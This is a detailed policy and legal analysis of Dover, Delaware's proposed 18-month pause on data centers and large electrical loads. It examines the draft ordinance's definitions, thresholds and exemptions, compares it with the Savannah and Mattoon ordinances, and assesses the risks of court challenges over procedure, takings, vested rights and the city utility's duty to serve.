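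### The attempt at a statewide pause

State Senator Eric Buckson, a Republican from Dover and a former Levy Court commissioner, pushed for Senate Bill 353, a statewide pause on data centers that failed in June. "Let's pump the brakes," he told WBOC in July, arguing that nobody fully understood how data centers affect local areas.

The bill needed a two-thirds vote in each chamber because it would have indirectly changed city charters, according to the Delaware General Assembly's summary. That meant 14 votes in the 21-member Senate, eight more than Buckson's side got in the 6 to 15 vote on taking up the bill. Some of the 15 may have objected to rushing the bill rather than to a pause, so the vote is only a rough guide to its support, but the bill was still far from passing. Supporters will need to introduce a new bill when the next General Assembly meets in January 2027.

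A statewide pause would have covered cities and counties alike, so developers couldn't have avoided it by moving a few miles. But it would have lasted only seven months, about as long as New Castle County needed to agree on zoning rules alone.

### Whether Kent County's rules push projects into Dover

Hall and Waddell's argument that Kent County's rules could push projects into Dover has some basis because developers have very few places to build on county land. Sarah Kiefer, the county's planning director, said only one vacant parcel had the right zoning, the former Reichhold Chemical plant site north of Dover. The county had identified a second site, south of Felton, that it could rezone.

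However, no project is known to have moved. Kiefer said nobody had approached the county about building a data center, so the new rules can't have driven an application away. The developer interested in Harrington had chosen a city long before the county acted, since Harrington began its ten months of study in about October 2025. Dover officials haven't said when they received their inquiries or whether those companies had first looked at county land. Both facts would help test the argument, and the city could probably release them without naming anyone.

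New Castle County offers another rough test of whether strict rules quickly push developers across a border. Its rules took effect in March, with a basic buffer more than three times as wide as the one Kent later adopted, but Kent received no applications before July. This is weak evidence because it covers only four months, and projects already under way in New Castle County were exempt and had no reason to move.

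Linda Parkowski told the Levy Court that no data center developers were calling the Kent Economic Partnership about the county, and that any project "will end up in a municipality". She didn't attribute this to the county's new rules. A simpler explanation is that cities and towns can usually offer water, sewer and power connections that rural land lacks, so developers may prefer them whatever the county does. In that case, Dover would need its own rules even if Kent County had none.

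The argument became somewhat stronger between August and October. Harrington refused data centers six days after Dover's committee meeting, and Frederica began considering its ban. A developer turned away by Harrington has a clearer reason to approach Dover than one deterred by a county ordinance that affects a single vacant parcel. Dover's pause could in turn send developers to Smyrna or Milford. Local pauses elsewhere have the same gap. In Maryland, WBOC's *Caroline County approved one year moratorium on data centers* reported that the county's pause didn't cover a town that was considering a project.

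Dover could also have closed the gap by copying Kent County's ordinance. *Kent County considers data center regulations* (Hale, 2026) reports that the county had offered its draft as a model for cities and towns. Copying it would have set rules on distance and noise within weeks, but the council would still not have known whether the city had enough power or what to charge for it.

### The objections from business and labor

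Parkowski had some reason to ask Dover to finish sooner so that it wouldn't look closed to business. Her organization had just helped Kent County write an ordinance in seven weeks. Even at New Castle County's slower pace, Dover would have zoning rules by about May 2027, eleven months before the pause is due to end.

Hall's assurance that the city wasn't closing its doors may satisfy data center companies, but other employers have more reason to worry if the final ordinance kept the draft's pause on any facility asking for more than 5 MW. A manufacturer that needs 6 MW could then be delayed by a dispute about data centers.

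A pause with a fixed end may also be easier for a company to plan around than a slow approval process. The mayor of Dagsboro said applications for rezoning and subdivisions in Sussex County took two years on average, and called this a "de facto moratorium". Dover's pause is shorter and has a known end date, but it has this advantage only if the city is ready to process applications promptly afterward.

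The unions' objection is about jobs. About 60 building trades representatives came to New Castle County's March meeting to oppose restrictions, and roughly as many residents and advocates wanted stronger ones. Billy Papili, a retired pipefitter, said the area had no good jobs and urged the council to compromise so that the projects could go ahead. Starwood promised hundreds of jobs and millions in tax revenue, according to WHYY's *Proposed Delaware City data center hits major setback from environmental regulators*.

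Some people on opposing sides had closer views than the crowds suggested. James Maravelias, president of the Delaware Building Trades, told Spotlight Delaware that the state should find a way to create jobs and put guardrails on the industry. Dustyn Thompson, the Sierra Club's state director, said his group wasn't trying to stop every data center but wanted protections in place first. A short pause that ends in workable rules could satisfy both of them, while a ban would not create the jobs the unions want.

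The jobs argument is also weaker in Dover than near Delaware City because the likely project is much smaller. If Starwood's "hundreds of jobs" meant 900, a 35 MW data center would provide about 26 at the same rate per megawatt. The true number could be higher, since small data centers probably employ more people per megawatt, and construction would bring more work for a year or two. But Dover has no application yet, so the pause isn't currently delaying any proposed jobs.

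### Which measure suits which city

A city should first check whether its zoning code already allows data centers. If it clearly doesn't, as in Harrington, the council can study the question for as long as it likes without a pause. If the code allows them, or if a developer could plausibly call one a warehouse or an office building, the city risks having to approve one under the current rules until it acts.

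Zoning rules alone are probably enough when the main concerns are noise, water and distance from homes, and the council can agree within a couple of months. Kent County had a model to work from and no applications to dispute. If agreement is likely to take longer, a pause can keep developers from filing under the old rules. A pause works best before anyone has applied, and as far as the public record shows, no one had applied in Dover.

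A ban suits a town that would refuse any data center regardless of what a study found. For such a town, an 18-month study would waste staff time and mislead developers about their chances. A town that adopts a ban gives up any tax revenue or jobs from data centers, and it should get legal advice first, as Kent County did. A statewide pause works better when developers are moving from one town to another to avoid local rules, but a city can't adopt one and, judging by the Senate vote, shouldn't wait for one.

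Dover's case for a pause depends mostly on its electric utility. The council could copy most of the zoning rules it needs from its neighbors, but it has to work out for itself how much power the city can spare and at what price. If that takes longer than writing the zoning rules, Dover could adopt the rules first and keep the pause only for projects too large for its electric system to supply safely. That would address much of Parkowski's objection without committing the city's power too early.

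## Writing the ordinance: what it stops and what it exempts

A few definitions and lists in the ordinance determine which projects Dover's pause would delay. The fullest public version is the City of Dover's August draft, which the council may have changed before the October vote. Hall told Spotlight Delaware in August that she would work on the language with feedback from city staff.

News reports of the vote don't make clear what changed from the August draft. Marble described a moratorium on the construction of data centers, Myers and Landon a moratorium on new applications, and Hale a moratorium on AI data centers. Their headlines and summaries don't mention the other large power users that the draft would have paused, so the council may have dropped them. But Delaware Public Media also called the measure a freeze on AI data centers in August, when the draft clearly covered more, so the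 shorter description is weak evidence of a change.

A pause limited to AI data centers would also be hard to enforce, because a company can use the same building for AI one year and ordinary cloud storage the next. The August draft avoids that problem by covering nearly every kind of data center. Anyone with a project in Dover should ask the city clerk for the signed ordinance, since small changes to the draft's wording would affect who has to wait.

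### What counts as a data center

The draft defines a data center as a facility "primarily engaged in housing computer servers" or similar equipment. The definition lists AI, cloud computing, cryptocurrency and colocation (renting space in one building to several companies for their servers). It sets no minimum size in floor area or megawatts.

This prevents a developer from avoiding the pause by dividing a large data center into small ones. But a local internet provider that wanted a 0.3 MW server building would also have to wait 18 months, even though the building's demand would be about 0.2% of Dover's estimated peak.

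The word "facility" could cause disputes. If it means a whole building, an office with a server room isn't a data center. If it can mean a single room, the pause could cover almost any large employer's server room. The whole-building reading is more natural, but the draft doesn't rule out the other one. It also doesn't explain how to measure "primarily", which matters because servers might fill a third of a building's floor space but use 90% of its electricity.

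Cleveland, Ohio, avoided much of this in July. Its three-month pause covers only standalone projects, where the data center is the principal (main) use of the property, according to the City of Cleveland's *Cleveland City Council Approves Temporary Pause on New Standalone Data Centers* (2026). Dover could borrow the phrase "principal use" and add a minimum size.

A minimum of 1 MW would probably be low enough. A data center of that size, running at 90% of capacity, would use about 7,900 MWh a year, or roughly 1% of Dover's estimated electricity sales. If the city charged it one cent per kWh too little, a household using 1,000 kWh a month would pay about 11 cents more each month. Dover would need a rule that counts related sites together, because a developer could split a project to stay under the minimum.

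### What counts as a large load

The draft also covers "large electrical load facilities". A facility qualifies if it requests a new electric service (a connection to the utility's lines) above 5 MW, needs more than 5 MW in total through several services, or meets any other threshold set by the city's Electric Department.

For a utility of Dover's size, 5 MW is a reasonable threshold, because a customer using that much nearly all the time would add about 5% to the city's electricity sales. But the threshold is less useful if the Electric Department can change it. The department could lower it to 2 MW without a council vote, and a company reading the ordinance wouldn't know that it had to wait. The department couldn't use the same clause to exempt a facility above 5 MW, which would still meet the original test. The council could prevent changes without a vote by requiring a public one before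 any new threshold applied.

The main test is the size of the electric service a company requests, so a factory that generated most of its own power might fall outside the pause. That makes sense if the concern is Dover's power supply. The test for several services is less clear because it refers to total "electrical demand", which could include power the factory generates itself.

The wording could also cover a very large apartment complex, where each home has its own connection. At a peak of 4 kilowatts per home, it would take 1,250 homes to reach 5 MW. Bay Village, the largest of the recent housing examples in the August packet, has 250. Housing is unlikely to reach the limit, but a short exemption would remove the doubt.

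### What the city would have to stop doing

The draft would bar the city from moving a covered project forward. Staff couldn't accept, process, review or approve an application. The city couldn't rezone the land, approve a conditional use, divide the site into lots, approve a site plan, issue a building permit or sign an agreement to supply utilities. It also couldn't issue a certificate of occupancy, which allows people to start using a building.

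The ban on utility agreements matters most in Dover because the city sells the electricity. A company moving into an existing building might need few planning approvals, but it would still need power. If the ordinance stopped only planning approvals, the Electric Department could commit the city's spare capacity while the council was still studying how much there was.

The ban on certificates of occupancy would also help the city stop someone from filling an existing warehouse with servers. However, it could prevent a company that had a valid permit and had nearly finished its building before the pause began from using that building for up to 18 months. As far as the public record shows, no data center in Dover is in that position, but a factory asking for more than 5 MW could be. The city could avoid the problem by withholding certificates only when a building changes use or got its permit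 after the pause began.

The draft doesn't make clear whether staff could still talk to developers. An inquiry isn't an application, so a conversation is probably allowed, but a cautious employee might think the ban on "review" covers it. The draft should expressly allow meetings and requests for information. Dover will need realistic figures for its study, and developers know how much power their equipment uses and how far they can reduce that use when demand is high.

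The draft bars approvals for "new" data centers without explaining whether an expansion counts as new. Suppose a company with a 2 MW data center wanted to add another 2 MW in the same building. The project could probably go ahead, because the data center already exists and the additional service is below 5 MW. A competitor opening a separate 2 MW data center would have to wait.

### Applications already filed

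Under the draft, the city would freeze any application that was complete when the pause began, unless the applicant withdrew it. The draft doesn't mention incomplete applications separately, but staff couldn't process those either.

The draft doesn't specify which rules would apply when the city resumed work on a frozen application, or whether the application would keep its original filing date. If the old rules applied, the pause would only delay the project, but new rules might require the company to redesign it. A developer deciding whether to keep paying for an option to buy land would want to know which rules would apply.

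The city manager could recommend limited exemptions, subject to council approval, to avoid two kinds of legal claim. An owner might claim that the pause violates a vested right, which is the right to finish a project under the old rules because it had advanced far enough. An owner might also claim that the pause is a taking, meaning that it deprives the owner of property to such a degree that the Constitution requires compensation. The draft sets no deadline for decisions on exemptions and doesn't list the documents an owner should submit.

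### Who is exempt

The draft exempts government facilities, hospitals, universities and public safety facilities. It also exempts routine maintenance, existing telecommunications facilities and infrastructure owned by public utilities. Existing industrial users can expand if their electrical demand grows by less than 20%.

Most of these exemptions depend on who uses the power and set no limit on how much they use. Delaware State University could therefore add a 20 MW computing center during the pause, while a manufacturer couldn't open a 6 MW factory. The state government could build a data center of any size. It is less clear whether a private company could build one and lease it to the state, because "government facilities" could refer to ownership or to use.

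The city has good reason not to delay an emergency room or a fire station. But a large university computing center would draw on the same substations and power contracts as a private one, and other customers could face the same costs. The city could limit the exemptions to 5 MW of new demand per site and let the council approve anything larger.

The telecommunications exemption has a similar gap. A company could fill the empty rooms of an old telephone exchange with rented servers and argue that the building was still an existing telecommunications facility. The utility exemption has the opposite problem, since it would probably leave out a privately owned battery that charged at more than 5 MW. Such a battery could help reduce Dover's capacity costs if it supplied power when demand was highest.

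The 20% rule also needs a baseline and a limit on repeated use. The draft doesn't specify whether to measure growth from a plant's highest demand, its average demand or the maximum in its contract. Nor does it prevent a company from expanding several times, and four successive increases of 19% would double a plant's demand.

### The draft applied to particular cases

The city couldn't accept an application for a 0.3 MW server building or a 4 MW data center, because both are new data centers. The 5 MW threshold applies to other kinds of facilities.

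A new 6 MW factory would also have to wait, even though the draft lists manufacturing among its favored industries. The exemption for industrial growth applies only to existing users. The company could avoid the pause by first requesting exactly 5 MW, which doesn't exceed the threshold, and then expanding by 19% once the factory was running. That would bring it to 5.95 MW, almost the same amount of power, but the owner would have to plan and build the factory in two steps.

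Hydrogen is the most awkward case. In July the council voted to allow clean hydrogen facilities in the city (Hale, 2026, *Dover City Council opens door to clean hydrogen plants in city limits*). The new zoning text, *Ordinance #2026-10* (City of Dover, 2026), requires site development plan approval for uses in the manufacturing zone. The August draft, which reached the committee four weeks after the vote, would bar the city from giving that approval to a plant asking for more than 5 MW. A plant that splits water with electricity would reach that limit at around 2.3 metric tons of hydrogen a day.

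The draft does not exempt hydrogen, although it lists hydrogen first among favored industries. The pause would stop the announced hydrogen plant, a project the council had just changed its zoning code to attract, unless the plant needs less than 5 MW from the city or the council added an exemption before October.

A hospital's own server hall is exempt if it is inside the hospital, and the building isn't primarily a data center anyway. A separate server building across town is harder to classify. It would be exempt if "hospitals" includes everything a hospital owns, but not if the word covers only places that treat patients. If the hospital rented space in another company's data center, that company would probably have to wait, even though the hospital relied on the servers just as much.

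An existing 10 MW plant could grow by 15%, to 11.5 MW, under the exemption. If it grew by 25%, to 12.5 MW, it would lose the exemption, but the pause might still not apply because the request would be for only 2.5 MW of new service. The total would exceed 5 MW only if the city counted the power the plant already used, and the draft appears to do that only for facilities with several connections.

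The 20% exemption suggests that the drafters meant to count existing demand in every case. If only the increase counted toward the 5 MW threshold, the exemption would matter only to plants already using more than 25 MW, and Dover probably has few customers that large, if any. But the ban covers "any new Data Center or Large Electrical Load Facility". If "new" applies to both, an existing plant could expand by any amount. The owner of the 10 MW plant would therefore have a reasonable argument for going ahead, though the city would also have one for refusing.

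Dover could protect its power supply without stopping these employers. It could require any project above 5 MW that isn't a data center to get written confirmation from the Electric Department that enough capacity is available, and to sign a contract to pay for new equipment. The 6 MW factory could then open if that capacity were available.

### How Savannah and Mattoon chose their thresholds

Savannah, Georgia, limited its pause to data centers and chose a higher threshold. Its ordinance, which was up for adoption on 27 August 2026, covers new data centers designed for 10 MW or more and expansions that would bring an existing one to that size (City of Savannah, *Adoption of an Ordinance Imposing a Temporary Moratorium*, 2026). Staff can check the figure against engineering documents and applications for electric service.

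A separate rule barred applications during the pause to convert existing warehouses and industrial buildings of 200,000 square feet or more to data centers. It applied regardless of how much power the data center would use or whether the building had a tenant. According to the ordinance, developers had shown more interest in these conversions, and Savannah wanted to keep the buildings for industrial employers. The warehouse plans near the St. Georges Bridge raised a similar problem in Delaware.

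Savannah's wording isn't entirely consistent. The warehouse rule applies regardless of electrical capacity, but a list of exclusions exempts all data centers below 10 MW from the ordinance. A 4 MW data center in a 250,000-square-foot warehouse fits both clauses. The warehouse rule probably prevails because it is more specific and the ordinance repeats it, but the drafters could have avoided the conflict by adding "except in converted warehouses" to the exclusion.

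Mattoon, Illinois, measured size by area. The City of Mattoon's pause covers new data center developments larger than 21,780 square feet, which is half an acre. The city's announcement doesn't make clear whether that means floor space or land. Assuming that it means floor space, a 4 MW data center would be covered if it used less than about 184 watts per square foot:

4,000,000 watts ÷ 21,780 square feet ≈ 184 watts per square foot

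Older data centers often fall below that level, while buildings full of AI equipment can use several times as much. At 500 watts per square foot, a 10 MW data center would need only 20,000 square feet and could fall outside the moratorium. Area is a poor measure for a city whose main concern is electricity, but planners can easily check it on a drawing, so it may suit a city mainly concerned with large buildings.

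The table shows how all three texts apply to the same projects. The Savannah and Mattoon entries are for projects inside the city that don't qualify for a special exception.

| Project | Dover's August draft | Savannah | Mattoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 MW server building of 3,000 square feet | Paused | Allowed | Allowed |
| New 4 MW data center | Paused | Allowed, unless it converts a large warehouse | Paused if larger than 21,780 square feet |
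| New 6 MW factory | Paused | Allowed | Allowed |
| Hydrogen plant above 5 MW | Paused | Allowed | Allowed |
| Small server hall inside a hospital | Allowed | Allowed | Probably allowed |
| Hospital's separate 4 MW server building | Unclear | Allowed, unless it converts a large warehouse | Probably paused if larger than 21,780 square feet |
| Existing 10 MW plant growing by 15% | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
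| Existing 10 MW plant growing by 25% | Unclear | Allowed | Allowed |
| New 35 MW data center | Paused | Paused | Almost certainly paused |

All three would stop the 35 MW project that is Dover's main concern, and Savannah's and Mattoon's would do so without delaying the factory or the hydrogen plant. But Dover shouldn't copy Savannah's threshold, because a 9.9 MW data center could still apply and could add about 11% to Dover's electricity sales. A lower minimum for data centers and a capacity check for other large customers would fit Dover's system better.

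Mattoon also applies its pause to land up to 1.5 miles outside the city, where it has zoning authority. Dover's draft applies only within the city limits.

### When the pause ends

The draft would let the council extend Dover's 18-month pause by passing another ordinance and finding that more study was necessary. It sets no limit on the length or number of extensions.

Savannah's pause would last 155 days, and the city could extend it once by up to 60 days if it hadn't finished its study. The total couldn't exceed 215 days, less than half of Dover's initial term. Another clause doesn't count days when a court order blocks the ordinance, which conflicts with the 215-day maximum if the order lasts long enough. A drafter could keep both rules by stating that the maximum also excludes those days.

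Mattoon's pause renews every year until the council changes or ends it, while Dover's and Savannah's expire after a set term, after which developers could apply again. Dover's approach puts more pressure on the council to finish its rules, but if the study runs late, the pause could end before the city has any. A single extension with a fixed maximum would reduce that risk and still give businesses a final date.

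### Signs of a badly drafted pause

The draft adds together several connections to one facility, but it has no rule for two facilities with the same owner, so a developer might avoid the moratorium by splitting a project. Two related companies, each planning a 4.9 MW factory on neighboring lots in Dover, could probably get 9.8 MW in total while a single 6 MW factory had to wait.

Savannah tried to prevent this by counting nearby or related data centers as one. Its rule covers sites within 1,000 feet of each other, sites that share equipment such as a substation, and sites under common ownership or control, which can mean a 25% stake. If the city manager decides that several projects count as one, the decision must be in writing and include findings of fact. The developer then has 30 days to appeal to the city's elected leaders.

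But any one of those connections is enough under Savannah's definition. Two unrelated companies with 6 MW data centers 900 feet apart would count as a single 12 MW project, and both would have to wait. Another clause requires the city manager to consider ownership, distance and shared equipment together, so the two clauses could conflict. Dover could require common ownership and at least one other connection, such as a shared substation or neighboring lots. That would cover the two related factories without delaying a company because of its neighbor's plans.

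The city can find loose definitions more easily by having two employees separately apply the draft to the same list of projects. If they disagree about the 10 MW plant or the hospital's separate building, applicants will too. The city should fix those clauses before the vote, when changing them won't appear to favor a particular company.

A drafter should also compare each restriction with the reasons for it. Dover's findings describe data centers that need tens or hundreds of megawatts, so they are a poor reason to stop a 0.3 MW building. The findings about limited capacity support some control over large factories. But the draft also states that data centers demand much more electricity than traditional manufacturing, and that Dover needs to save power for manufacturers. Both statements support treating factories differently from data centers more than they support pausing both.

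Savannah's reasons match its restrictions more closely. Its ordinance explains separately why the city wanted to stop warehouse conversions, why it included occupied buildings and why it needed a rule against splitting projects.

The mismatch in Dover's ordinance may have come from combining two versions of the text. The opening pages mention growing interest from developers twice, once for data centers and other large loads and once for data centers alone. The purpose clause promises rules for data centers and other large loads, while the synopsis promises them only for data centers. If the adopted ordinance still has that inconsistency, a manufacturer could wait 18 months for rules that don't mention factories.

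## Making the pause stand up in court

A developer trying to overturn Dover's pause would probably begin by arguing that the city had no power to adopt it or that the council skipped a required step. Either argument could end the pause for everyone, whereas a claim that it violates an owner's property rights usually helps only that owner. Because Dover sells the electricity, a company could also argue that the city has a duty to supply it with power.

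### The city's power to adopt a pause

American cities get their powers from their states, and state laws on moratoria differ. In *Moratorium Nation*, Bommarito (2026) surveyed the law in all 50 states and found that 13 have statutes that expressly authorize moratoria, while Pennsylvania and Virginia prohibit local ones. Loudoun County, Virginia, the largest data center market in the world, concluded that it couldn't lawfully pause applications, so it ended by-right approval instead.

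Delaware appears to have no statute that expressly lets a city adopt a moratorium, and the closest state court ruling left the question open. In January 2007, Kent County's Levy Court stopped accepting applications for large housing subdivisions for 270 days. A developer, Upfront Enterprises, sued in the Court of Chancery, which hears many of Delaware's land-use disputes. In *Upfront Enterprises, LLC v. The Kent County Levy Court, et al*, Noble (2007) ruled against the county because of how it had adopted the pause, but declined to decide whether the county had the power to impose one.

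Noble also did not decide where that authority would come from. It could be part of the zoning power that the state gives local governments, or part of the police power, the general power to protect public health, safety and welfare. He cited decisions from Connecticut and Louisiana in which courts found the authority in the police power, and one from Pennsylvania in which the court refused to infer it from the zoning power.

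Dover probably has a better argument than the county had. Delaware's home rule law lets a city of at least 1,000 people amend its charter to take on any power that the legislature could grant and hasn't denied. Dover's August draft relies on the charter and the police power but doesn't cite a charter section. The city attorney should add one if it exists. Courts elsewhere generally find an implied authority to adopt moratoria, according to the legal treatise *Chapter 23 Land Use Moratoria*.

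Senate Bill 353, the failed statewide pause, offers a little more support. The Delaware General Assembly treated it as an indirect amendment of city charters, which suggests that its drafters thought decisions about accepting applications belonged to cities. But that isn't a court ruling, and the bill would have taken those decisions away from cities.

If Dover has the power to impose the pause, a judge is unlikely to second-guess its reasons for doing so. Courts normally uphold a local land-use rule if reasonable people could disagree about whether it serves the public, a standard known as "fairly debatable". Bommarito found that fewer than one in four moratorium texts contained the findings that courts expect. Dover's draft has findings under twelve headings. The weak ones, such as the finding on planning reserves, which gives no figures, would matter more in a dispute about electric service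 than in a general challenge to the pause.

### Notice, hearings and the Planning Commission

Procedure is the greater risk. Bommarito reports that courts most often strike down moratoria for procedural defects, and Kent County lost in 2007 for that reason. State law required the county to send any change in its zoning rules to its planning commission before the change took effect, and the Levy Court hadn't done so.

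The county argued that its moratorium wasn't a zoning change. It had put the ordinance in a separate chapter of the county code and described it as an administrative instruction to staff. Noble rejected this, writing that it was hard to imagine "a more dramatic change to a zoning regulation" than refusing applications. The statute made no exception for temporary measures, so he also rejected the argument that they needed less procedure.

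The planning commission requirement in that case applies to Kent County, not to Dover. But under *Del. Code tit. 22 § 304*, which governs cities, no zoning restriction can take effect until the city has held a public hearing, with at least 15 days' notice in a newspaper. Section 305 applies the same rule to amendments.

This could be a serious problem for Dover. If the first reading was on 28 September, as seems likely, the final vote came 14 days later. A notice published on the day of the first reading would have been one day short. The city could have published earlier, and the draft's cover page has a space for the date of a public hearing. The newspaper notice and the minutes would show whether the council met the requirement. Public comment at the August committee meeting wouldn't count unless the city had advertised that meeting as a hearing on the ordinance.

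Dover would have difficulty arguing that its pause isn't a zoning measure. The draft's first finding claims the power to enact "temporary land use regulations", and the draft stops rezonings, conditional uses and site plans. After the Kent County decision, calling the pause something else probably wouldn't persuade a Delaware judge.

Sections 304 and 305 require a hearing and notice, but the city's own zoning code may also require a referral to the Planning Commission. Noble's opinion quotes an earlier Kent County case in which the court asked whether the county had followed both state law and "its own regulations". Dover sent the commission an ordinary rezoning for Bayhealth Medical Center in 2025, so the council would need a good explanation for leaving the commission out of a decision that affects every industrial site in the city.

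An emergency finding might not fix these problems either. Section 304 has no exception for emergencies, so Dover would need to find one in its charter or another law. The council would also have to show that an emergency existed. Two months passed between the August draft and the final vote, and officials never said publicly that anyone had filed an application.

On 26 June 2007, hours after Noble refused to suspend his ruling against Kent County during an appeal, the Levy Court adopted a new moratorium without public comment. It relied on a state law that lets counties respond to public emergencies. The emergency, according to the ordinance, was that developers planned to file applications for about 2,000 building lots, which would overwhelm a short-staffed planning office. Eric Buckson, who as a state senator later pushed for the statewide pause on data centers, was one of the commissioners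 the developers sued.

In August, Noble declined to block the emergency moratorium while the case continued. Upfront, which had won its case in June, still couldn't move its project forward. Noble's second opinion, *Upfront Enterprises, LLC v. The Kent County Levy Court* (2007), explains that the developers hadn't shown they could meet the county's new requirements for schools, roads and other services. The county would have rejected their applications anyway, so the moratorium wasn't causing them irreparable harm.

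That is some comfort for Dover, but the city had no comparable permanent rules in place in October. If a judge struck down its pause, a developer could apply under the existing code the same day. The court might even treat the pause as if it had never existed. A 2009 opinion in the Kent County litigation, also titled *Upfront Enterprises, LLC v. The Kent County Levy Court*, describes "void ab initio", meaning void from the start, as the clearest term for a moratorium adopted without the required procedure. On that view, a developer whom Dover had turned away in November could argue that the city should treat the application as filed then.

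Challengers may have little time to bring such a claim. Delaware law gives them 60 days to contest a zoning ordinance after the city publishes notice of its adoption. If Dover published that notice on 13 October, the deadline is 12 December 2026. But the city can rely on this deadline only if the pause is a zoning measure, in which case it also had to hold the zoning hearing.

The council could remove most of this risk by adopting the pause again with 15 days' notice, a hearing and a Planning Commission review. This might take about seven weeks, the time scheduled for the Bayhealth rezoning from first reading to final action. The city should leave the October ordinance in place meanwhile, so that there is no gap in which developers can file applications. I would do this before anyone sues, because the meetings would cost much less than a lawsuit.

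### When a delay becomes a taking

An owner could also claim that the pause is a taking, for which the city would owe compensation. The leading case on moratoria is *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2002.

Lake Tahoe, on the border of California and Nevada, was losing its clarity because runoff from new buildings fed algae. The regional planning agency stopped nearly all construction on the most sensitive land while it wrote a new plan. Its two moratoria lasted 32 months, from August 1981 to April 1984. Landowners argued that they were owed compensation automatically, because they couldn't build anything during that time.

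The Court disagreed, 6 to 3. Under an earlier case, a rule that permanently removes all of a property's economic value is nearly always a taking. The landowners wanted the Court to treat the 32 months as a separate piece of property that had lost all its value. The majority instead considered the owners' whole interest in the land, including the years after the moratoria ended. The dissenting justices thought the owners had in effect faced a ban of almost six years, because other restrictions followed the moratoria.

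The ruling doesn't make every temporary halt legal. Courts judge each case using three factors from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978): how much the rule costs the owner, how much it interferes with the owner's reasonable expectations for the investment, and what kind of government action it is. They also consider the length of the delay. The majority in *Tahoe-Sierra* wrote that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism", but accepted that 32 months could be reasonable.

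Dover's 18-month moratorium is just over half as long as the Tahoe moratoria, and the restriction is much narrower. An owner who can't build a data center can still build a warehouse or a small factory. If a company bought a site for $2 million with money borrowed at 7%, waiting 18 months would cost it about $210,000 in interest, or 10.5% of the price. In *Penn Central*, the Supreme Court cited older cases in which it had upheld rules that cut a property's value by 75% or more.

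The second factor also favors the city in most cases. A company that bought land after August 2026 had reason to expect a pause. A company would have a better claim if it bought earlier, after city staff assured it that a data center was allowed and power was available. The third factor depends on whether the council actually studies the subject. Bommarito found that where state law sets no limit, courts most commonly uphold pauses of six months to a year. Dover's lasts eighteen months, so the city should be able to explain why it needs the extra time.

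A second 18-month term would be riskier because it would bring the total to 36 months, longer than the Tahoe moratoria. The city would need a record of steady work to defend it. If a court did find a temporary taking, Dover would owe compensation for the period of the delay but wouldn't normally have to buy the land.

### Projects that had already started

Delaware courts used to decide whether an owner had a vested right to finish a project mainly by looking at whether the owner had a permit and had spent money relying on it. In *In re 244.5 Acres of Land* (2002), the Delaware Supreme Court adopted a more flexible test that weighs the public interest in the new rule against how far the owner had relied in good faith on the old one. A permit is still strong evidence, but an owner without one may have a claim.

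A company that only asked Dover's Electric Department about power almost certainly has no vested right. It may have paid consultants, but it hasn't relied on anything the city approved. All the data center inquiries that Dover officials have described publicly seem to be of this kind.

A filed application is harder to judge. In Kent County, Upfront bought land, paid $6,100 in county fees, and designed three subdivisions with about 450 homes before it had a permit. The planning office accepted its concept plans and authorized it to apply for preliminary approval, without warning it that the rules might change. In August 2007 Noble hadn't decided whether any of this created a vested right. A data center developer in the same position could make a respectable argument that it had one, especially if the city had encouraged it to keep spending. But Dover could answer that protecting the whole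 city's power supply is an important public interest.

The owner of a half-built project with a valid permit has the strongest claim, especially if the city withholds the certificate of occupancy. Many places avoid this problem with a clear exemption. The Town of New London's *160D Article 17 Moratoria* (2021), a North Carolina code, generally exempts projects with valid building permits unless there is an imminent threat to public health or safety. The code of Caroline County, Maryland, bars any moratorium from infringing vested rights.

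Dover's draft has no general protection of that kind, only exemptions that the City Manager can recommend to the council. These are meant to let the city allow a project to go ahead if its owner has a strong case, instead of paying compensation or risking a ruling against the whole pause.

The exemptions can also delay a lawsuit. A federal court usually won't hear a takings claim until the city has taken a final position on the property, so an owner may have to request an exemption first. But the draft gives owners no formal way to request one. It also sets no deadline for an answer, so an owner who had waited six months could reasonably argue that the city had refused.

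Without written criteria, an owner whose request fails can also claim that the council favored someone else. Savannah's pause includes objective standards for exceptions and a separate provision on vested rights. Little Rock's proposal, *An Ordinance to Establish a Temporary Eighteen-(18) Month Moratorium*, provides an administrative relief procedure. Dover could add an application form, a list of required evidence and a 60-day deadline without weakening its pause.

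### The city utility's duty to serve

Dover could face claims under utility law as well as zoning law, because the draft also stops the city from signing utility agreements. In American law, a utility that offers service to the public generally has to serve everyone in its area on reasonable terms. This duty matters most when customers can't buy from anyone else. The utility can still charge a large customer more if that customer costs more to serve.

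A city may refuse service for reasons related to the utility itself, but courts have been less willing to let it use the utility to control growth. In *Robinson v. City of Boulder* (1976), the Colorado Supreme Court ruled that Boulder couldn't deny water and sewer service to a development just because the project conflicted with the city's growth plans, though it would have accepted a lack of capacity as a reason. Colorado's courts later narrowed that ruling. In *Swanson v. Marin Municipal Water District* (1976), a California appeals court upheld a halt on new water connections because the district faced a shortage.

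Neither decision binds a Delaware court, but together they suggest how Dover should defend its pause. A possible shortage of power for a data center is a much better reason than a preference for a different industry, and the August draft gives both. The finding about planning reserves would be the most useful evidence in this kind of case, if the Electric Department can support it with numbers.

The moratorium is hardest to defend for small data centers. Dover would refuse service to a new 0.3 MW server building while still serving a new 4.9 MW factory, which would need 16 times as much power. The city couldn't easily justify that by citing a power shortage. Exempting data centers below a certain size would remove the problem. For larger ones, the city could offer to supply power once capacity is available and the customer agrees to pay for the equipment, because a conditional delay is easier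 to defend than a flat refusal.

The city should also check its published terms of electric service. If they entitle any applicant who meets certain conditions to power, the council should amend them to match the pause. The draft ordinance doesn't mention these terms, and it lacks a severability clause, which would keep the rest of the ordinance in force if a court struck down one part. Such a clause, or a separate utility ordinance, might let Dover keep its limit on power agreements even if it lost the zoning case.

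### Lawsuits in 2026 and other legal limits

Bommarito reported in April 2026 that litigation over moratoria was under way in several jurisdictions. There appears to be no final ruling yet on how courts will treat a data center pause, and no public sign that anyone has sued Dover. For now, lawyers rely mainly on older cases about houses, sewers and quarries. Those cases are still useful because the procedural rules are the same whatever the building is for. In the North Carolina case *Sandy Mush Prop. v Rutherford County*, for example, a county had enacted a halt on building permits without giving enough notice of the hearing.

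The few data center cases may also be a poor guide to the risk of a lawsuit. A company with several possible sites may find it cheaper to go elsewhere than to sue, while one that has already bought land has more reason to go to court. Dover's risk is low now mainly because it has no known applicant.

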